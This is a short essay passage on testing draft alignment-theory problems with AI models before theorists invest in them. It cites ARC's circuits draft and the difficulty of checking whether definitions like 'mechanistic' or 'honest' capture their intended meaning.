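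It now makes sense to test a draft problem on a model before any theorist spends months on it, by asking the model to prove it, refute it and find the easiest way to satisfy it. A current model would probably have noticed quickly that seven random samples were enough to satisfy ARC's first draft about circuits. But each repair can move the statement further from the original concern, and a draft that no model can break may no longer be worth solving. After every change, someone still has to ask what a solution would reveal about a trained network. Delegating that question to an AI system would run into the difficulty that Bowkis and colleagues describe, because no benchmark measures whether a definition of "mechanistic" or "honest" captures what people meant by the word.
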